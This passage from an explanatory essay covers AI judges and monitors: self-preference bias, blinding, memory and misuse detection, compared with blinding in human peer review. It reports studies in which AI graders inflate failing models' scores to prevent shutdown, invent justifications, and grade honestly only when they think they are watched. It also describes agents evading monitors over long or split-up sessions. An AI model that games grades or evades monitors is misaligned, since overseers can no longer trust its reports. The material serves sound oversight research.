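The second equation contains b/7 because the sibling is one of the seven "other judges" in the original measure. The solution is a ≈ 1.39 and b ≈ 1.16. If the averages weight every judge equally, using the sibling as judge instead of the author would remove only about a sixth of the bias.

### Rewriting answers to disguise their style

If familiar wording causes part of the bias, a developer could reduce it by rewriting every answer before the judge reads it. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tested this on two Qwen2.5 judges. Rewriting the answers in a humorous style lowered the larger model's self-preference score from 2.0% to 1.2% and the smaller one's from 8.4% to 5.9%. A style the researchers called attractive lowered the scores to 1.4% and 7.2%. The rewriting removed 14% to 40% of the measured bias. The researchers checked that the rewriting had barely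 changed the answers' meaning, and suggest that content may account for some of the remaining bias.

*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) describes a stronger test in which the judge itself paraphrased the competing answer, so that both answers would be in its own words. The judge became better at recognising its own answer and favoured it more, although the researchers had expected the paraphrase to neutralise stylistic cues and reduce self-preference further. They suggest that once the wording no longer differed, the judge relied on the answers' content and agreed with its own. A clumsy paraphrase could also have made the competing answer worse, which would explain some of the increase in preference but not the better recognition.

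Rewriting can also destroy what the judge is supposed to assess. Style is a large part of a story's quality, and rewriting changes it. In a medical answer, changing "may reduce the risk" to "reduces the risk" turns a cautious claim into a false one. A language model that restyles the covering note on the bookshop's patch might correct a mistake in it without anyone noticing, and the judge would then approve a note the agent didn't write.

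Code is easier to standardise, because an automatic formatter can change the spacing and line breaks without changing what the program does. Renaming variables and deleting comments would hide more of the author's style, but a reviewer needs the original names and comments to decide whether the next engineer will understand the code.

Length presents the same difficulty. In the medical study, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.3 places higher. Some of that improvement may come from padding and some from useful detail, and cutting every answer to the same length would remove both.

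### Past dealings with the author

A judge may also have information about how the author has treated it before. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* describes experiments set at a fictional company, where one AI model graded another and had information about their earlier interactions. An honest grade would lead to the other model being shut down, which nobody had asked the grader to prevent.

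Graders raised the scores of failing models above the shutdown threshold. In *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, Kahn (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro invented elaborate technical reasons for marking wrong answers as correct. In its written reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash weighed accurate scoring against protecting its partner. In some cases, a model pretended to grade accurately when it thought people were monitoring it and altered the scores when it thought they weren't.

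Across all the protective behaviours in the study, including score inflation, models did more for partners that had cooperated with them, but they also protected uncooperative ones. Deleting that history would probably reduce score inflation without ending it. An honest grade always threatened the other model in these scenarios, so they don't show whether a friendly history raises scores when nothing depends on the result.

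Other researchers repeated part of the work and added a version in which the graded party was a human employee who would be fired for a low score. The four models they tested protected AI peers no more than they protected humans. Loyalty among AI systems is therefore not needed to explain the behaviour, and hiding that the author is an AI model would probably not prevent it. The samples were so small that the study could have missed a moderate difference, and the rates for one model differed from the original results by more than 20 percentage points.

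### Knowing what the verdict will cause

Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, tested how information about the consequences of its scores affects a judge that has been given no history. They collected 1,520 responses, ranging from plainly safe answers and refusals to subtly harmful and openly harmful ones. Three judges labelled each response safe or unsafe, first with a neutral prompt and then with each of three short notes, each with one sentence about what the scores would cause. In one note, models with consistently low scores would be retrained. In another, they would be permanently removed from service. In the third, models with consistently high scores would reach millions of users.

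Judgments shifted most clearly on subtly harmful answers to prompts from HarmBench, a safety benchmark. The table shows the share of these answers that each judge called unsafe.

| Judge | Neutral prompt | Low scores mean retraining | Low scores mean removal | High scores mean wide release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
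| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 31.3% |

DeepSeek-R1 flagged 30% fewer of these answers when told that high scores would lead to wide release. The researchers had predicted the opposite, because approving a harmful model is more dangerous if millions of people will use it.

The typical effect was much smaller. On HarmBench, three judges, four kinds of response and three notes give 36 comparisons with the neutral prompt. The share of responses called unsafe fell in 30 of them, rose in 3 and stayed the same in 3. On WildGuard, another safety dataset, it fell in 16, rose in 13 and stayed the same in 7. The paper reports average shifts of between −2.2 and −3.5 points for each pairing of judge and note across the two datasets. Its detailed results average out to between −0.3 and −2.6 points, which is still an overall shift towards leniency, but about half as large.

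Some of that leniency was an improvement. With the retraining note, Qwen2.5 72B wrongly flagged 7.3% of the plainly safe HarmBench answers, down from 10%, but it missed 5.3% of the openly harmful ones, up from 4.0%. This looks at least partly like a looser threshold rather than a weaker ability to tell safe answers from harmful ones.

It's also unclear whether the judges were reacting to the consequences. Each note presented the evaluation as part of something important, such as a safety audit or deployment decision, while the neutral prompt contained no note. The threat of removal and the promise of wide release pushed verdicts in the same direction on HarmBench, so any serious note may have been enough to shift them. A control note of the same length about something irrelevant would have tested this.

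DeepSeek-R1 was the only judge that wrote out its reasoning. Gupta and colleagues searched that reasoning for words related to the notes and report no matches in 4,560 judgments. They conclude that anyone reading the reasoning would be unable to see the bias. The absence of matches is suspicious because the search terms included "consequence" and "production", which one would expect to appear somewhere in thousands of discussions of harmful requests even if the judge ignored the note. The detailed results also list only about 3,500 DeepSeek-R1 verdicts under the three notes. The label experiments showed that judges can leave an influence out of their explanations, but the peer-preservation graders sometimes wrote down what influenced them.

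### Which cues a developer can hide

Of the information that could be withheld from a judge, the consequences for the author are the least needed, because a judge can decide whether an answer is harmful without knowing whether a low score leads to retraining. Some mistakes are more serious than others, but software can account for that. The judge returns a score, and the program applies a pass mark that reflects how much worse a missed fault is than a false alarm. A judge that can open files needs more care, because the peer-preservation graders learned about their relationship with the other model from documents in their working environment.

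Deleting names and author types takes almost as little work, although the developer has to find every copy. The program that runs the judges should keep the names, because it needs them to assign each piece of work to a judge from another model family. In the medical study, GPT-5.6 Sol came fourth out of eight when every judge's ranking counted, but it would fall to fifth, behind Claude Sonnet 5, if models' rankings of their own answers were excluded. A panel dilutes self-preference, but a benchmark with Sol as its only judge would have the full bias.

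Records of past dealings are just as easy to delete, but some are useful evidence, like the bookshop's notes about skipped tests. The developer can keep the useful ones and delete remarks about how friendly or cooperative the author has been, which are irrelevant to whether a patch works.

Rewriting can only partly disguise the style of a piece of work, and nothing can hide the opinions in it, because the judge has to assess them. When the author believes something false, catching the mistake requires a judge that doesn't share the belief, or a check against something outside the models, such as a test or a doctor.

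## What does a judge without history miss?

Some faults don't show in a transcript, so a judge can find them only by checking it against outside information. Suppose the bookshop adds an assistant that answers customers' questions. A customer asks which delivery address the shop has on file, and the assistant gives an address in the right town. If that address belongs to someone else, the assistant has leaked private data, but the judge can't tell from the exchange alone. To catch the leak, it needs the customer's record or a second exchange to compare with the first.

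### What one transcript cannot show

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, works out how well the best possible judge could do with a single transcript. Let P₀ be the distribution of transcripts from clean runs and P₁ the distribution from runs with a leak. A judge approves some set A of transcripts and blocks the rest. Its balanced accuracy is the average of the share of clean transcripts it approves and the share of leaks it blocks:

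½[P₀(A) + 1 − P₁(A)] = ½ + ½[P₀(A) − P₁(A)]

The total variation distance, TV, is the largest value that P₀(A) − P₁(A) can take for any choice of A. No judge of single transcripts can therefore do better than

½ + ½TV

If clean and leaking runs never produce the same transcript, TV is 1 and a perfect judge is possible. If a tenth of leaks show a value of the wrong kind, such as a blood type in place of an address, and the rest look ordinary, TV is 0.1 and the limit on accuracy is 55%. If the two distributions are identical, TV is 0 and the best possible judge does no better than a coin flip. A more capable model or longer reasoning can't raise the limit, but more evidence can, because the same formula then applies to the transcript and the evidence together, and their TV is at least as large as the transcript's alone.

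Xu tested this with 40 kinds of personal information, each with four equally plausible values. A program drew two of them at random, and a coin flip decided which one belonged to the customer. Clean and leaking transcripts therefore had identical distributions. The table gives average balanced accuracy for groups of six to nine models.

| What the monitor had | No comparison rule | With a comparison rule |
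|---|---|---|
| One transcript | 50.5% | 50.4%, imagining a second run |
| Two transcripts | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| One transcript and the customer's true value | 68.2% | 100% |

The second transcript came from running the same request again after changing another customer's data. If the assistant's answer changed, it must have depended on that data. The monitor's rule was to block the reply if the two values differed and approve it if they matched. Monitors without this rule failed to use much of the evidence. The rule was useless to monitors that didn't have the second transcript, because the value they imagined for the second run matched the real one only 1.2% of the time, compared with 25% for choosing at random among the four values.

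The monitors also usually gave a verdict when they lacked the evidence for one. When Xu let them answer that they couldn't verify a transcript, they gave that answer only 12.6% of the time.

Accuracy on single transcripts stayed between 49.6% and 50.3% as Xu increased their length from 2 to 64 turns, but using more runs helped. In a version where the assistant reworded its replies freely, a leak could go undetected only if all k runs happened to show the same one of the four values, which has probability (1/4)^(k − 1). With two runs, an ideal monitor approves all the clean replies and catches 75% of the leaks, for a balanced accuracy of 87.5%. The models reached 88.4% with two runs and 99.3% with four.

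A monitor's performance also depends on what it compares. When a reply could leak something besides the requested information, monitors that compared only the requested value caught 1.4% of these additional leaks. Monitors told to block any difference caught 90.4% of them, but also blocked 75.7% of clean replies.

A judge that sees only one transcript has the same problem with sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. An answer that agrees with the user may be honest, and only a second run in which the user takes the opposite view can show that it isn't. Monitors scored 49.6% on single transcripts and 83.9% with two runs and a rule, but individual models ranged from 50% to 100%. A developer would have to test each monitor on each kind of fault.

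A rerun differs from memory because it is made specifically for comparison, and a judge in a fresh session can receive one too. An old transcript about a different request would rarely be close enough to compare. The customer's true value is more like something a judge might remember, and it helped most when the monitor had a rule for using it. The models were also old, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models may use a comparison better, but they face the same limit when they have only one transcript.

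Judges also miss many problems that are visible in a single transcript. When every leaked value was of the wrong kind, a 20-line program caught them all, while nine models averaged 60.9% accuracy. Xu also tested seven of those models with an instruction to check the kind of value, and their accuracy rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. A developer should try such an instruction before concluding that a judge needs more history.

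### Harm spread over several requests

A person can split a harmful project into requests that each look ordinary, then combine the results outside the AI system. Anthropic reported a 2025 case in which attackers used Claude Code against about thirty targets through separate tasks that looked like routine security work. Anthropic identified the misuse by combining evidence from different sessions.

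Three papers compare monitors with and without a record of earlier requests. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tests them on harmful projects split up within one conversation. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) studies users who spread the work over separate sessions. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) studies campaigns spread over several accounts.

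| Test | Caught without the record | Caught with the record | Wrong flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation (Pramod and colleagues) | 78.4%, reading only the current message | 95.6%, reading the whole conversation | At most 10% of harmless conversations |
| One user's sessions (Isak and Dressman) | 44.6%, judging each session alone | 72.0% with selected messages, 75.0% with a running inventory | About 4–6% of all flags |
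| Several accounts (Brown and colleagues) | 75.0%, judging each conversation alone | 81.1–87.2%, adding related conversations | 2.7% of harmless conversations without the record, 2.4–3.1% with it |

In each test, the monitor with a record caught more harm than the one without, at a similar rate of false alarms. The gain was largest across separate sessions, each of which could look harmless on its own.

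Isak and Dressman's inventory records what a user has obtained, not how suspicious the user seemed. Experts first list the parts that each kind of harmful project requires. After every session, a model reads the assistant's outputs and marks any listed parts they contain. The software adds these parts to the user's inventory and flags the user once it contains enough parts of one project. The other memory kept the 20 messages most similar to descriptions of known harms. The two differed by only about 5 of 168 harmful cases. Both depend on descriptions written in advance, and the harmful histories covered only two kinds of project.

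An inventory that never removes a mark also accumulates mistakes. If each harmless session has a probability f of producing a particular false mark, and mistakes are independent, the probability of having that mark after N sessions is

1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

If f, the chance of a false mark in a harmless session, is one in a thousand, the chance of at least one false mark is 9.5% after 100 sessions and 63% after 1,000. A busy, harmless user could eventually acquire enough false marks to trigger a flag. Isak and Dressman found that extra harmless sessions did little damage to detection, but they added those sessions to harmful histories, where a false mark can't cause a false alarm. Letting marks expire would reduce the problem, but the judge would then miss harmful projects that proceed slowly.

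Brown and colleagues' software groups requests with similar content, without knowing which accounts belong together. When enough evidence has built up in a group, a second monitor reads the most suspicious requests. About 99% of traffic passed through with almost no extra delay. The gain narrowed as harmless traffic grew. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the monitor with a record caught 65.8% of campaigns and the best ordinary monitor caught 55%, both at a false-positive rate of 1.47%. Harmful conversations may be even rarer in real traffic. An early version also kept ambiguous examples in its record for too long, which caused many false alarms.

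Reading a whole conversation also creates problems. The monitor that caught 95.6% of harmful conversations often flagged them before the agent had done anything harmful. Its first flag fell between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the project in only 16.6% of cases. When Pramod and colleagues showed a monitor the same conversation but asked it to judge the agent's current action instead of the purpose of the requests, that share rose to 43.3%. The change made an even bigger difference for prompt injections, where the monitor that judged purpose had an AUROC of 0.52, close to random guessing, and the monitor that judged actions reached 0.99. Judging purpose probably worked poorly because the planted text was present whether the agent obeyed it or refused.

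With most of the models tested, even monitors that judged actions flagged 28–48% of conversations in which the agent refused at the point where it would first have done harm. A record of suspicious requests can therefore lead a monitor to flag a session in which nothing harmful happened. One model wrote all the conversations in this benchmark, so error rates in ordinary use may differ.

Software can keep a record across sessions without telling the judge who the user is, by matching sessions by account and passing on only the combined record. But the software still has to keep users' names, and Pramod and colleagues note that a monitor is a form of surveillance over users.

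### Background facts

Judges without history also miss things because they don't know what a team's own terms mean. Suppose the bookshop's engineers use "dead orders" for orders that are waiting for payment. A patch that deletes dead orders would look like routine cleanup to a newcomer, but it would delete orders that customers may still pay for.

Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) wrote 194 English requests for *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, containing slang or references to events from after July 2024, close to the end of the judges' training data. Whether a request was safe depended on what the new term meant. Adding a short explanation of the term raised F1 by 0.06 on average across the judges, or about 10%, and made some smaller models competitive with GPT-5.2.

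Explanations gave no consistent benefit on 779 items in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, probably because the judges could already interpret most of the regional terms. Irrelevant explanations did little harm. However, judges seldom changed their verdicts when new information or a new definition of safety contradicted what they had learned in training. A judge that has firmly learned that dead orders are cancelled orders might keep approving the patch even when given the correct definition.

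A developer can copy such facts into the instructions for every fresh session, as with the ban on altering the payments database, if somebody knows in advance which ones the judge will need. But some facts depend on what happened in the session, like the origin of the job name that Claude Code's monitor couldn't trace.

### Consistent standards

Judges in fresh sessions usually agree with themselves about identical items. They may still treat similar items differently when the instructions leave a question open. Suppose the bookshop's rules don't say whether a payment patch needs a server-side check, and each fresh session demands one with probability p. Two similar patches then get different treatment with probability

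2p(1 − p)

If p is 0.9, that is 18%. A judge that could read the first ruling and always followed it would treat both patches alike.

Consistent rulings can still be wrong. If a server-side check is necessary, fresh sessions would get about 10 of every 100 such patches wrong. A system that always follows its first ruling would have a 90% chance of getting them all right and a 10% chance of getting them all wrong. The expected number of errors is the same, but when the system follows precedent, every error comes from the first ruling. Human review is therefore more valuable, because correcting that ruling corrects every later one.

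The developer can then add the corrected ruling to the instructions without the scores and arguments that led to it, so earlier scores don't anchor the judge. But a written standard may not be enough if it conflicts with what the judge learned in training.

### Lessons from past cases

Legal judgment prediction directly tests what a judge can learn from precedent. *VERDICT* (Liao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that reads the facts of a Chinese criminal case and predicts the statute, the charge and the prison term. One model drafts an opinion, and another checks it against the law and a memory of past cases. The memory holds both precedents and short rules that a model drew from groups of similar precedents.

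On court judgments from 2025, the full system named the right statute in 90.6% of cases. Accuracy fell to 88.5% without the short rules and to 86.6% without any memory, so precedents and rules each accounted for about half of the gain from memory. Removing all memory increased the share of wrong statutes by more than two-fifths. On an older dataset, it lowered accuracy from 85.4% to 82.6%. Memory made little difference to accuracy on prison terms in the 2025 cases (45.7% with it, 44.7% without).

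One case shows how a stored rule can change a verdict. A man who had been drinking at an outdoor barbecue stall hit a stranger with a bottle because the stranger had looked at him. The system first drafted a verdict under the statute on intentional injury. The checking model then found a rule, drawn from earlier cases, that treated violence in a public place to vent anger as an offence against public order. The checking model rejected the draft, and the system chose the correct statute.

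Like oversight, this task requires a judge to apply general rules to particular facts, but it is easier in that courts have already published the answers. Liao and colleagues stored a case as a precedent only if their system's final answer matched the court's. Most monitors never learn whether an action they approved was harmful, so they can't filter their memories as reliably. The legal AI system also reads a finished account of the facts, whereas a monitor may read messages that an agent wrote to influence it. The result shows that well-checked precedents can help a judge, but not that a monitor would gain four points from keeping its own past verdicts.

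*AgentAuditor* (2025) applies a similar idea to the safety of AI agents. A model selects representative records of past agent behaviour and writes a worked evaluation of each. For each new record, the system adds the evaluations of the most similar cases to the judge's context. Because the same model writes these evaluations and later judges with them, it can store a mistaken evaluation in memory and later treat it as support for the same mistake.

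Past cases may also help less when an agent misbehaves in a new way. For *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a small monitor on up to 153,581 examples, including known kinds of misbehaviour. The monitor improved mainly on similar behaviour and not reliably on unfamiliar kinds. Training changed the model's weights, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about a memory that the judge reads. But a judge with a library of cases about skipped tests would have the same difficulty with an agent that has started writing empty tests.

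### What judges store and what can go wrong

You and colleagues divide the memories of current judging systems into three kinds.

| Memory | What it holds | Error it can carry forward |
|---|---|---|
| Steps within a run | Searches, findings and open questions from the current evaluation | An early misreading directs all the later checks |
| Stored evidence | Images, document pages, test reports and other material from the case | A report is out of date, or an extract leaves out the important part |
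| Lessons from past cases | Failure patterns, worked evaluations and rules | One wrong lesson affects many unrelated cases |

A fact-checking judge called TALE keeps the first kind. After each search, it adds the query, a summary of the evidence and its reflections to a running record, and uses that record to decide what to search for next. If it misreads a date in the first source, it may spend the remaining searches looking for support for the wrong year. The mistake normally doesn't carry over to later runs. Errors like this led the developers of the early prototype described above to remove its memory.

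Stored evidence is safer in one respect, because the judge can reopen the original. If the memory keeps a page from the bookshop's test log, the judge can check that page at a later step instead of relying on a summary. But the judge has to notice when the evidence no longer applies, since a test report for the first draft isn't reliable evidence about the second.

Lessons last longest and apply most widely. In Liao and colleagues' system, each lesson is a rule that gains confidence when it passes checks and loses confidence when it fails them. The software deletes rules whose confidence falls too low. It also merges rules that are nearly the same and adds up their confidence, up to a fixed maximum. If those rules came from the same mistaken reasoning, adding their confidence counts one mistake several times, as a panel does when its judges all read the same score.

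What a judge gains from memory depends largely on when the software updates it. You et al. describe judges that save something after every step, summarise once the record grows too long, or save a lesson only after an outcome. Saving every step preserves mistakes along with findings, and summarising can remove the detail that would have corrected those mistakes. Waiting for an outcome gives the software a basis for choosing which lessons to keep, provided the outcome is correct.

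### Longer records are harder to read

The strongest reply to the case for memory is that history makes the input longer, and many judges read long inputs badly. *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025) found that models became less reliable, often unevenly, as the input grew, even on deliberately simple tasks. *Classifier Context Rot* (Martin and Roger) found that frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, missed dangerous actions more often when monitoring longer transcripts. Transcripts from coding agents often exceed 500,000 tokens, while earlier tests of monitors rarely went beyond 100,000.

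*Classifier Context Rot* also reports that all three monitors tested were much worse at detecting even obviously dangerous actions in the middle of a long transcript than the same actions in a short one. More reasoning usually helped. An agent that couldn't evade a monitor in a short session might succeed late in a long one, so testing only on short transcripts can make a monitor look safer than it is.

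The average can hide large differences between models. When Xu gave seven monitors two transcripts and the comparison rule, five did as well or better when the transcripts grew from 2 to 64 turns. The other two lost up to 39 points, and their results on short transcripts did not predict this.

Choosing what to keep may work better than supplying everything. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, compared a judge that read every message from all sessions with one that read only the 50 messages a ranking program considered most important. In a harder version of the test, where software had softened the wording of harmful requests so that they stood out less, the share of attacks caught by the judge with the full log fell by about half. A judge that read each session alone did similarly worse, but the judge with the selected messages did not show a similar drop. The full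 log fitted well within the model's context, so the loss didn't come from cutting off old messages. The evidence is preliminary, because each version had only 54 scenarios and all the judges came from one model family. Azarafrooz also works for a company in this field.

Xu cites a 2026 study by Hills and colleagues that found a similar pattern in code review. An agent spread a hidden task over several pull requests. Monitors that were only shown more of the earlier changes remained easy to evade. In a group of monitors, one tracked suspicious links between changes, which helped cut the share of gradual attacks that went undetected from 93% to 47%.

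Selection brings back part of the original problem, however. A program that ranks messages by how suspicious they look may discard an ordinary-looking request whose importance becomes clear only three weeks later. Isak and Dressman saw a related failure when they repeated material from one session many times. The copies filled the 20 places in the short memory, and its recall fell from 59% to 43%, while recall with the inventory stayed between 62% and 73%. A developer can keep the complete record outside the judge's context and let the judge request parts of it, which gives the judge a chance to recover a message that the ranking program left out. Alternatively, the developer can run a judge with selected history alongside a blind one.

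## What has blinding done for peer review?

Scientists were hiding authors' names from reviewers long before AI models could review papers, and a few journals and conferences have run experiments on the practice. In peer review, researchers assess a colleague's paper before a journal or conference decides whether to publish it. In single-blind review, the reviewers know who the authors are, but the authors don't know who the reviewers are. In double-blind review, neither knows who the other is. Fields differ in which they use. Of the 56 outlets Walker and Rocha da Silva examined in *Emerging trends in peer review* (2015), 40 showed reviewers the authors' names and 11 hid them. Most of the 40 were in medicine and the natural sciences.

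Good experiments are scarce. *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* explains that journals usually forbid authors to submit a paper to two places at once, and that the outcome matters too much to authors for organisers to interfere with it freely. Most existing experiments cover a single journal or conference, and some of their results conflict.

### Reviewers who can see the authors

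*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) reports an experiment that compared the two systems at a computer science conference. The researchers split the reviewers at random into two equal groups and assigned each of 500 papers to two reviewers from each group. Everyone read the same anonymised files, but the reviewing software showed the single-blind group the authors' names and affiliations. The researchers used the double-blind reviews as a measure of each paper's quality, then looked for anything else that predicted whether a single-blind reviewer would recommend acceptance.

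| The paper has | Odds of a positive single-blind review | If the chance would otherwise be 30% |
|---|---|---|
| A famous author | × 1.63 | 41% |
| An author from a top-50 university | × 1.58 | 40% |
| An author from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook | × 2.10 | 47% |
| A female author | × 0.78 (could be chance) | 25% |

Seeing the names moved reviewers' support towards some papers and away from others. It didn't make reviewers more generous overall, since the two groups gave almost the same scores on average.

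Names also affected which papers reviewers wanted to review. Single-blind reviewers volunteered for 19.9 papers on average, compared with 24.9 for double-blind reviewers, and they tended to choose papers from top universities and companies. Some of the favourable reviews may therefore have come from people who asked for a paper because they already liked the author's work.

The analysis has another weakness, because two blinded reviews are a rough measure of quality. The scores of two double-blind reviewers of the same paper had a correlation of 0.38. The average of two such scores has a reliability, meaning the share of its variance that reflects something both reviewers saw, of

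2 × 0.38 / (1 + 0.38) = 0.55

If famous authors do write better papers, adjusting for this measure removes only about 55% of the difference in quality, and the other 45% looks like favouritism. For this to explain the whole effect, famous authors' papers would have to be better by roughly 0.75 standard deviations of the quality measure, and papers from the four companies by about 1.1. Gaps that large seem unlikely, so favouritism probably explains some of the effect, but the figures in the table may overstate it.

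Sending one manuscript to many reviewers avoids this problem, because every reviewer judges the same work. Okike and colleagues did this in an experiment published in JAMA in 2016, which Tomkins and colleagues summarise. Working with an orthopaedics journal, Okike's team sent 256 reviewers a fabricated study that carried the names of two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. Of the 119 who completed a review, those who could see the names had about three times higher odds of giving a favourable verdict than those who could not.

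In a larger experiment, Huber and colleagues (2022) used a real finance paper that a Nobel laureate had written with a little-known early-career researcher. They approached 3,300 potential reviewers and varied which author's name the reviewers saw, according to *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025).

| Name shown | Reviewers who recommended rejection |
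|---|---|
| The laureate | 22.6% |
| Neither author | 48.2% |
| The early-career researcher | 65.4% |

The anonymous version falls between the other two. Hiding the names would have hurt the laureate by about 26 percentage points and helped the newcomer by about 17. The experiment used only one paper, and its reviewers weren't deciding on publication, so the effect in ordinary review could be much smaller.

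Other trials found weaker or different effects. Rebecca Blank's trial at the American Economic Review, published in 1991, randomly assigned 1,498 papers to be reviewed with or without the authors' names. Tomkins and colleagues report that authors at the top and bottom institutions fared about the same either way, while those in the middle did better when reviewers saw their names. They estimate that top-50 institutions had almost no advantage in that trial, with an odds multiplier of 1.02. A randomised trial at the journal Functional Ecology, which Fox and colleagues published in 2023, found that authors from richer and more English-proficient countries did better when reviewers saw their names, but found no sign that hiding names changed how women fared relative to men.

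Comparisons without random assignment are harder to trust. After the database conference SIGMOD adopted double-blind review, one analysis found no change in how often senior authors got in, but another analysis of the same data, using a more standard statistical test, found the opposite. *Peer review trends in six fisheries science journals* reports that rejection rates were on average 58% higher, in relative terms, for double-blind submissions. But only 1,515 submissions were double-blind, compared with 26,856 single-blind, and the two groups may have differed in quality.

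In a famous 1982 test, Peters and Ceci resubmitted twelve published psychology articles to the journals that had printed them, using invented authors from obscure institutions. The journals recognised three as resubmissions and rejected eight of the other nine. This test has a similar gap. It had no comparison group that kept the original names, so the rejections could reflect prestige bias or how unpredictable reviewing is. When the machine learning conference NeurIPS later sent some papers to two separate committees, the results implied that a second committee would accept only 38–64% of the papers the first had chosen.

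### Different papers or better papers?

The experiments on names show that blinding changes which papers reviewers favour, but not that it leads journals to publish better ones. An author's record is evidence about a paper, and reviewers may do well to use it. Pataranutaporn and colleagues cite a 1994 study in which Laband and Piette found that journals were more likely to accept papers by authors with ties to their editors. Those papers were also cited more often, so the editors may have been using what they knew to pick good work.

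Testing whether blinding improves selection requires a measure of quality that doesn't come from the reviewers. Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026) tried such a test in *Bias at the Borderline*, using 10,416 borderline papers from 2019 to 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference that publishes its reviews of both accepted and rejected papers. Reviewers score each paper, and an area chair decides the borderline cases. Among papers with the same scores, the acceptance rate was 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points lower for those without an author from a top-25 institution.

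The researchers then looked at how often the papers were later cited. Papers from outside the top institutions received fewer citations, both among accepted papers and among rejected ones. If chairs held outsiders to a higher standard, outsiders' papers should have been cited more than papers from top institutions with the same scores. Only unusually strong papers by outsiders would have been accepted, and the rejected ones would have included good work.

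That is evidence that outsiders were not held to a higher standard, but it does not prove that the decisions were fair. A paper from a famous laboratory attracts more readers, and so more citations, even if it is no better. The team adjusted for how widely the authors' earlier work had been cited, but that may not remove the advantage completely. They suggest that chairs may be using prestige as a guide to quality. If prestige is an accurate guide, a test like this would not detect its use, but double-blind review is still supposed to prevent it.

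The acceptance gap is also somewhat uncertain. When the researchers shuffled the prestige labels at random, gaps as large as those in the 2019–2025 data appeared often. They planned the same analysis for the 2026 conference before collecting its data, and found a gap of 2.8 points, a size that random shuffling rarely produced (p = 0.033).

### Reviewers who know an earlier verdict

Some conferences ask authors to declare whether another conference has rejected their paper. In *Prior and Prejudice*, Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020) tested how this information affects inexperienced reviewers. They asked 133 people, mostly master's and doctoral students, to review one of 19 unpublished papers. About half were told, in a checklist on the first page, that NeurIPS had rejected the paper. On average, those reviewers scored it 0.78 points lower out of 10 (95% interval 0.24 to 1.30). They also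 rated its quality, clarity and significance lower, while the difference for originality could have been chance. They were no less confident in their verdicts than the other reviewers.

A real rejection carries some information, so a small reduction could be reasonable. But selective conferences reject most of what they receive, and committees disagree so often that one rejection is weak evidence about a paper. The result resembles the anchoring seen in AI judges, though it comes from beginners, and experienced reviewers may react differently.

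Showing reviewers other people's scores after they have given their own has a different effect. In a 2019 experiment by Teplitskiy and colleagues, which *Prior and Prejudice* summarises, medical school faculty scored real grant applications and then saw scores, presented as other reviewers', that the researchers had randomly set above or below their own. Nearly half of the reviewers (47%) changed their score, almost always towards the ones they were shown. Because funding panels are supposed to reach agreement, some reviewers may have changed their score without changing their minds about the proposal. Later field experiments by Lane and colleagues found that evaluators moved more readily towards lower scores than higher ones, which would count against unusual projects.

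Speaking first in a discussion seems to matter much less. In *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020) studied 1,544 near-borderline papers at the ICML conference. After all the reviewers had submitted their reviews, the organisers asked the most positive reviewer to open the discussion and the most negative one to join later for 755 of the papers. They reversed the order for the other 789.

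The requests worked. On average, the reviewer who opened the discussion had scored the paper 4.03 out of 6 in the first group and 2.76 in the second. If reviewers followed the first speaker, papers in the first group should have been accepted more often. The conference accepted 21% of them and 25% of those in the second group, a difference that could easily be chance. The 95% interval runs from 8 points lower to 1 point higher for the first group, so any advantage from a positive opening is probably small.

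Reviewers' scores still moved closer together in both groups, and the average score hardly changed. That doesn't show the scores became more accurate. The same paper cites a 2000 study of medical care reviews by Hofer and colleagues, who found that discussion increased agreement within pairs of reviewers but not between pairs.

### How anonymity leaks

Deleting the names from a paper doesn't always hide its authors. Tomkins and colleagues cite a program by Hill and Provost that identified authors 40–50% of the time, and about 80% of the time for those with at least 100 earlier publications. It used only citations, which can identify authors because researchers tend to cite their own work. Human reviewers guess too, but other studies have found that they are often wrong.

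Language models may make it easier to guess who wrote an anonymous paper. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave Qwen2.5-72B a paper's title and abstract and asked it to pick the author from five researchers in the same field. It was right 42% of the time, compared with 11% for twenty graduate researchers. Picking at random would be right 20% of the time, so the human figure is oddly low. Chance is therefore a better baseline than the human score, and the model did about twice as well as chance.

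The model did worse when the alternatives were closer colleagues of the author. With candidates from a different database, the researchers added the model's top-ranked names to a shortlist until they accounted for half of its total confidence. The shortlist averaged 2.78 names and included the true author about 51% of the time, compared with 56% for a random list of that length. From a title and abstract, the model could mostly identify an author's topic, but it had trouble telling apart people who shared one.

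Reviewers can identify authors more simply from preprints, the versions posted online before review. A reviewer may already have read the preprint or may find it in seconds. The American Economic Association gave up double-blind review in 2011, partly because of cost and partly because search engines had made authors easy to find.

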